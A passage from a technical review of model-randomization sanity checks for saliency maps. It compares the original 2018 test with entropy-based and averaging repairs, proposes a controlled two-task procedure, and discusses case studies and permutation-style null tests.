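Averaging strongly raised the SSIM of the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap, and most of the gap must have other causes.

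Averaging the vanilla gradient over noisy copies of an image also turns it into SmoothGrad, so the repaired test no longer evaluates the method people would use. Hedström and colleagues acknowledged that noise is arguably a property of a method and that removing it could make the evaluation unrepresentative.

### Comparing the entropy of the maps

Their second version does without a similarity score. It sorts the values of a map into $B$ bins (they used 100), calculates the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and computes the entropy

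$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values spread evenly over the bins. The method's result is the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully randomized network's map $\hat{e}$:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues reasoned that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become less informative and its entropy should rise.

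They tested ten saliency methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small network, LeNet, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. No method was best in every setting. As a control, they included maps of random numbers. These got lower scores than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below the random maps.

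Entropy also has a weakness, because it ignores where the values are. For example, a map of eight pixels with six zeros and two ones has an entropy of 0.56. If randomization moves the ones to two other pixels, the entropy stays the same and the method scores 0, although the map now highlights a different part of the image. If the ones stay in place and two of the zeros become 0.5, the entropy rises to 1.04 and the method scores 0.85.

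Guided backpropagation could rank better because randomizing the weights raises the entropy of its map. According to Nie and colleagues, its map for a random network is a copy of the whole picture, while training removes parts of the background. A whole picture usually has more varied values than one with blank areas, and so higher entropy. Guided backpropagation would then score well for the same behaviour that made critics distrust it. Hedström and colleagues did not test this explanation.

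### Randomizing from the bottom up

Binder and colleagues had suggested that starting the randomization at the input might work better, since it destroys the strongly activated features first. Hedström and colleagues tried both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomizing just one layer at either end reduced accuracy to chance. SSIM fell faster from the bottom up, and the methods differed less. The guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

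*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows an even larger effect with a method that explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. In one example, randomizing only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map, while no correlation was higher than 0.30 in cascades from either end.

The direction of the cascade doesn't matter once the whole network is random, because both directions end at the same point. Yona and Greenfeld used fully random networks, so layer order doesn't affect their results. Studies differ, however, in what they count as full randomization. *Playing the network backward* replaced the weights of all convolutional and linear layers but left any other trained parameters, such as those in normalization layers, unchanged. The 2018 study randomized the normalization variables too.

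### How reliable the repaired tests are

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after a small disturbance to the images or weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. They compared the three versions in 16 combinations of network, data and saliency methods. One of the new versions scored highest in every combination, but often by less than a standard deviation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the averages across all 16 were 0.65 for the entropy version, 0.62 for the averaging version and 0.61 for the original.

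There is still no standard replacement. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposed one general measure of how well explanations match a model, to replace separate tests for each task.

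The results still depended on the task after the 2024 repairs. Hedström and colleagues used several data sets because earlier studies had found that results vary with the task, and their own rankings varied too. They noted that object size may affect the entropy version of the test. A small object can leave most of the trained network's map empty, so the entropy starts low and even a modest increase is large in relative terms.

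Neither repair checks whether the correct maps for the two networks differ, so Yona and Greenfeld's original complaint still applies. The entropy version also assumes that the correct map for a random network has higher entropy than the correct map for a trained one. This may well be false on MNIST, where a correct map of contributions is mostly blank for both networks, so its entropy may hardly change.

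## How to run the test and what a pass or a failure shows

To interpret a randomization test, an experimenter needs to know whether the method's map changed and whether the correct map should have changed. The 2018 tests measure the change in the method's map and rely on the assumption that the correct map should change too.

### Four possible outcomes

| | The method's map changes | The method's map stays nearly the same |
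|---|---|---|
| The correct map should change | The method depends on the model, though its map may have changed in the wrong way. | Evidence that the method ignores whatever differs between the models. |
| The correct map should stay the same | Evidence against the method, which is reacting to noise or to irrelevant details of the weights. | No evidence either way, because a faithful method and an edge detector give the same result. |

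Adebayo and colleagues counted a changed map as a pass and an unchanged one as a failure. This scoring is reasonable in the top row, but in the bottom row it passes unstable methods and fails faithful ones.

The experimenter is rarely certain which row applies. Let $q$ be the probability that the correct map stays the same. A method that ignores the model always returns an unchanged map, while a faithful method does so with probability $q$. An unchanged map therefore raises the odds that the method ignores the model, rather than being faithful, by a factor of $1/q$. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and $q$ is 0.9, an unchanged map raises the probability that the method ignores the model from 50 to only 53 percent. If $q$ is 0.1, the probability rises to 91 percent.

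One case in the bottom row requires no guess about the correct map. It is the case where two networks have different weights but compute exactly the same function. For example, for $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$ at the point (1, 1), the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation both return (1, 1). Replacing the ReLU for $x_1$ with two copies of itself, weighted 3 and −2 in the sum, leaves the function and its gradient unchanged. But guided backpropagation drops the copy with the negative weight and returns (3, 1).

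*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, calls this property implementation invariance and reports that the vanilla gradient has it but guided backpropagation doesn't. This counts against guided backpropagation on any task, as long as the correct map depends only on the function a network computes. Nobody builds real networks like the ones in the example, so it doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

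### A procedure

An unchanged map counts against a method only in the top row, so the experimenter should choose images and networks that belong there. The images need several regions that a network could plausibly use, such as a digit and a separate shape. Comparing two networks trained on the same images, one to name the digit and one to name the shape, is better than comparing a trained network with an untrained one, because both networks have learned something and the experimenter can say in advance where the map should move. To check that each network uses the intended object, the experimenter can remove each object in turn and record the change in the output. Keeping the digit and the shape in fixed, separate positions avoids the leakage that Shah and colleagues found when the relevant object could appear in either position.

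A similarity score such as SSIM shows that a map changed but not whether it moved to the right place. A simple alternative is to take the total absolute score on the two objects and compute the share $A$ that falls on the digit. The result of the test is then

$$D = A(x; M_{\text{digit}}) - A(x; M_{\text{shape}})$$

If the two objects are equally large and have equally strong edges, the expected values are as follows.

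| Map | $A$, digit network | $A$, shape network | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New random numbers for every network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine parts edge detector, one part correct map | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Correct map, if each network uses only its own object | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Random numbers get no credit here, although they get nearly the best possible result when the test uses SSIM. The mixture also gets a low score instead of a pass.

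The test should include an edge detector, which ignores the model, and the vanilla gradient, which depends on it by definition. If the edge detector gets a high $D$, something is wrong with the measurement. If the vanilla gradient gets a $D$ near zero, the images may be unsuitable or the measure too crude, and another method's low score then means little. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used a control of this kind when testing whether a driving network relies on the same evidence in a real scene and its simulated copy. They planted a known mechanism that the outputs alone did not reveal, and confirmed that their measure detected it.

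One pair of networks is not enough, because two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights also have somewhat different maps. The experimenter should train several networks on each task and check that the maps differ more between tasks than within each task. If one of the networks is untrained, the experimenter should draw its random weights several times and make the same check.

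The maps should keep their signs, because absolute values can hide that the evidence has reversed. The share $A$ uses absolute values because it measures only location, so a signed comparison should accompany it.

Class sensitivity needs its own test, which compares maps for two classes computed from the same picture and network. A high $D$ doesn't establish class sensitivity, because training may have removed the irrelevant object from the map regardless of which class is being explained.

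### The leaf images

The 2026 crop disease study *FedXCrop* is a useful case for the table because its result was mixed. Its classifier sorts photographs of leaves into 38 classes, each combining a plant with a disease or with "healthy", and was right on 99.4 percent of test images. The SmoothGrad maps kept rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.81 with the originals until the randomization reached earlier blocks, when the correlation dropped to 0.32. The researchers had assumed that a method that produces similar maps after randomization is "describing the image rather than the model", so they called this a partial failure.

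The trained layers that remained below the random ones are one rival explanation. Another is that the study used absolute values. The last layer is linear, so the score of a class is $v \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant, where $h(x)$ is the output of the layers below. SmoothGrad gives pixel $p$ the score $v \cdot J_p$, where $J_p$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to that pixel, averaged over the noisy copies. Replace $v$ with independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The new score then has mean zero and standard deviation

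$$c\, \lVert J_p \rVert$$

so its absolute value tends to be large wherever the trained layers respond strongly to the pixel. The original map tends to be large in the same places. Even an exact measure of sensitivity can therefore keep a high correlation of absolute values when only the last layer is random. With signs, the correlation would average zero over many random draws, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely and give opposite maps.

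The pictures could also contribute. Each shows a single leaf on a uniform background. Suppose that both maps rank every leaf pixel above every background pixel but agree on nothing else. If the background takes up a fraction $f$ of the picture, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 3f(1 - f)$$

Leaves cover about 60 percent of the picture in the study's larger sample of 380 images, which gives 0.72. That figure overstates the effect, because SmoothGrad's average score on the leaf was only about one and a half times its average on the background. The pictures alone can't explain the high values either, since the correlation was much lower once the whole network was random.

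This check used only 40 images, all from the four apple classes. The study reports no repeated random draws, so the rise from 0.75 to 0.81 after another block was randomized may be due to chance.

In the same study, the researchers also trained federated versions of the classifier, which learned from five simulated farms without pooling their photographs. These versions learned the task almost as well, so their correct maps should be fairly similar to the original classifier's. The SmoothGrad maps of the federated and original classifiers correlated at 0.61 to 0.67, lower than the 0.75 after randomizing the last layer. For Grad-CAM, the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 between trained classifiers and 0.39 after randomizing the last layer. The last layer therefore has unusually little influence on the absolute SmoothGrad map.

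That is a good reason not to use these maps to explain why the classifier chose one disease over another. But the study also advised against showing them to practitioners as evidence of what the model learned. The drop to 0.32 counts against this broader advice, because it happened when learned weights in lower layers were removed. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest also lowered the predicted probability faster than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest, though the study did not compare either method with a random ranking.

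A better test would use the same photographs to train one network to name the plant and another to name the disease. On a spotted apple leaf, the disease network should rely more on the spots than the plant network does, and the study already has rough colour-based masks of the spots. It might not, though, because some diseases affect only one plant, so the disease network could use the shape of the leaf as a clue.

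### Limits stated and verdicts repeated

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a trained network into the difference of two networks with non-negative weights, and uses them to build the saliency methods SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. It cites the known shortcomings of top-down randomization and calls the test a "complementary diagnostic tool". It then compares methods by how much their maps change, which Binder and colleagues had advised against. The table shows how similar the maps were before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16, so lower numbers mean more change.

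| Method | Signed rank correlation | Histogram of gradients | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Deconvolution | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| SplitGrad, six versions | 0.15 to 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

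The paper concludes that SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed much more than all the established methods, and infers an "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". Only the SSIM column supports this, and SSIM favours noisy maps. Gradient times input changed more than any version of the new methods when measured by rank correlation, and the vanilla gradient did when measured by the histogram of gradients.

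The study's other experiments include two suitable controls, a map of random numbers and the original image used as a map. On one measure of faithfulness, the random map scored better than Integrated Gradients and several versions of SplitCAM. But the randomization test includes neither control, so readers can't tell how low the scores would be for a map with no information in it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more careful in its general statements than in its verdicts on individual methods. It calls the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, and notes that the results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the data set. Its tables leave out these caveats. Citing the 2018 study, they list guided backpropagation as failing both the model and the label test, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing both. In that study, however, Integrated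 Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results, and the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly in the label test.

The taxonomy's advice on image models states that a failure implies "the heatmap does not depend on what the model has learned", but this follows only if the correct map should have changed. Its ten-item reporting checklist includes several useful items, such as the random seeds, whether the scores are signed, and the result of at least one randomization test. It does not include an explanation of why the correct maps for the two networks should differ on the images used. One sentence explaining this would let readers place a reported failure in the top or the bottom row.

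### Random networks as a statistical null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version of the comparison with random networks. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then randomizes the network $B$ times, applies the same method to each random version and computes $T$ again. The p-value is

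$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and the $T_b$ are the results for the random ones. If the trained network were just another random draw, its result would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$ results, and would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. That is also the smallest p-value the test can give, 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

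The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word representations that enter the network, and it survives a pass through random layers.

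The same problem arises with saliency maps if the same map is correct for both the trained and random networks. Suppose $T$ is the fraction of the map that falls on the bird, and a faithful method gives about the same $T$ for both kinds of network. The trained network is then no more likely than any random one to have the highest $T$. The table gives the probability of a significant result at the 0.05 level with 20 random networks, assuming the values of $T$ follow normal distributions with equal spread.

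| Average lead of the trained network, in standard deviations | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 84% |

With no lead, the test misses a faithful method 95 percent of the time. Increasing $B$ to 100 allows smaller p-values but does not change this rate.

For saliency methods, the paper suggests a different statistic, the correlation between the scores in a map and the measured effects of changing the input. A perfect method can fail this version of the test even when the correct maps for the trained and random networks differ. Its correlation is 1 on every network, trained or random, so every random result ties with the trained one and the p-value is 1. The proposal therefore works better for testing claims about a network, such as the claim that it learned to use the bird during training, than for testing whether a saliency method is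 faithful.

A different null would solve the problem for tests of saliency methods. The paper lists several, including partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks randomized, and recommends reporting which one was used. For example, twenty networks trained to name the shape could serve as the null for a network trained to name the digit, and $T$ would be the share of the map that falls on the digit. A faithful method should give the digit network a higher share than all twenty shape networks, for a p-value of 0.048. An edge detector would give every network the same share, for a p-value of 1.

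### Whether the condition is too weak

Yona and Greenfeld found that guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient both passed their test, and they worried that almost any method would pass a carefully run test. They suggested asking which method works better for a given task, instead of trying to rule a method out altogether.

A pass is weak evidence that a map is right. Most methods in use depend on the model in some way, and a poor method that depends on the model passes as easily as a good one. The original test seemed to separate methods more sharply partly because it also counted failures in the bottom row.

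A weak necessary condition can still exclude edge detectors and any method that simply returns the picture, and people can easily mistake the output of either for an explanation. It can also expose a flaw in a new method. *Hidden Monotonicity* traces the insensitivity of its own method, SplitLRP, to non-negative weights, which make the backward signal grow so large that changes near the output barely matter.

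The condition also becomes stricter as the two models become more alike. Guided backpropagation passes when the two networks have learned different tasks but fails when only the last layer or the explained class differs. The vanilla gradient passes in all three cases. This difference matters to anyone who needs to know why a network chose one class over another, provided the picture contains objects from both classes, so that the correct map should change. Passing still doesn't make the vanilla gradient accurate, and it scored poorly on Rao and colleagues' grids of photographs.
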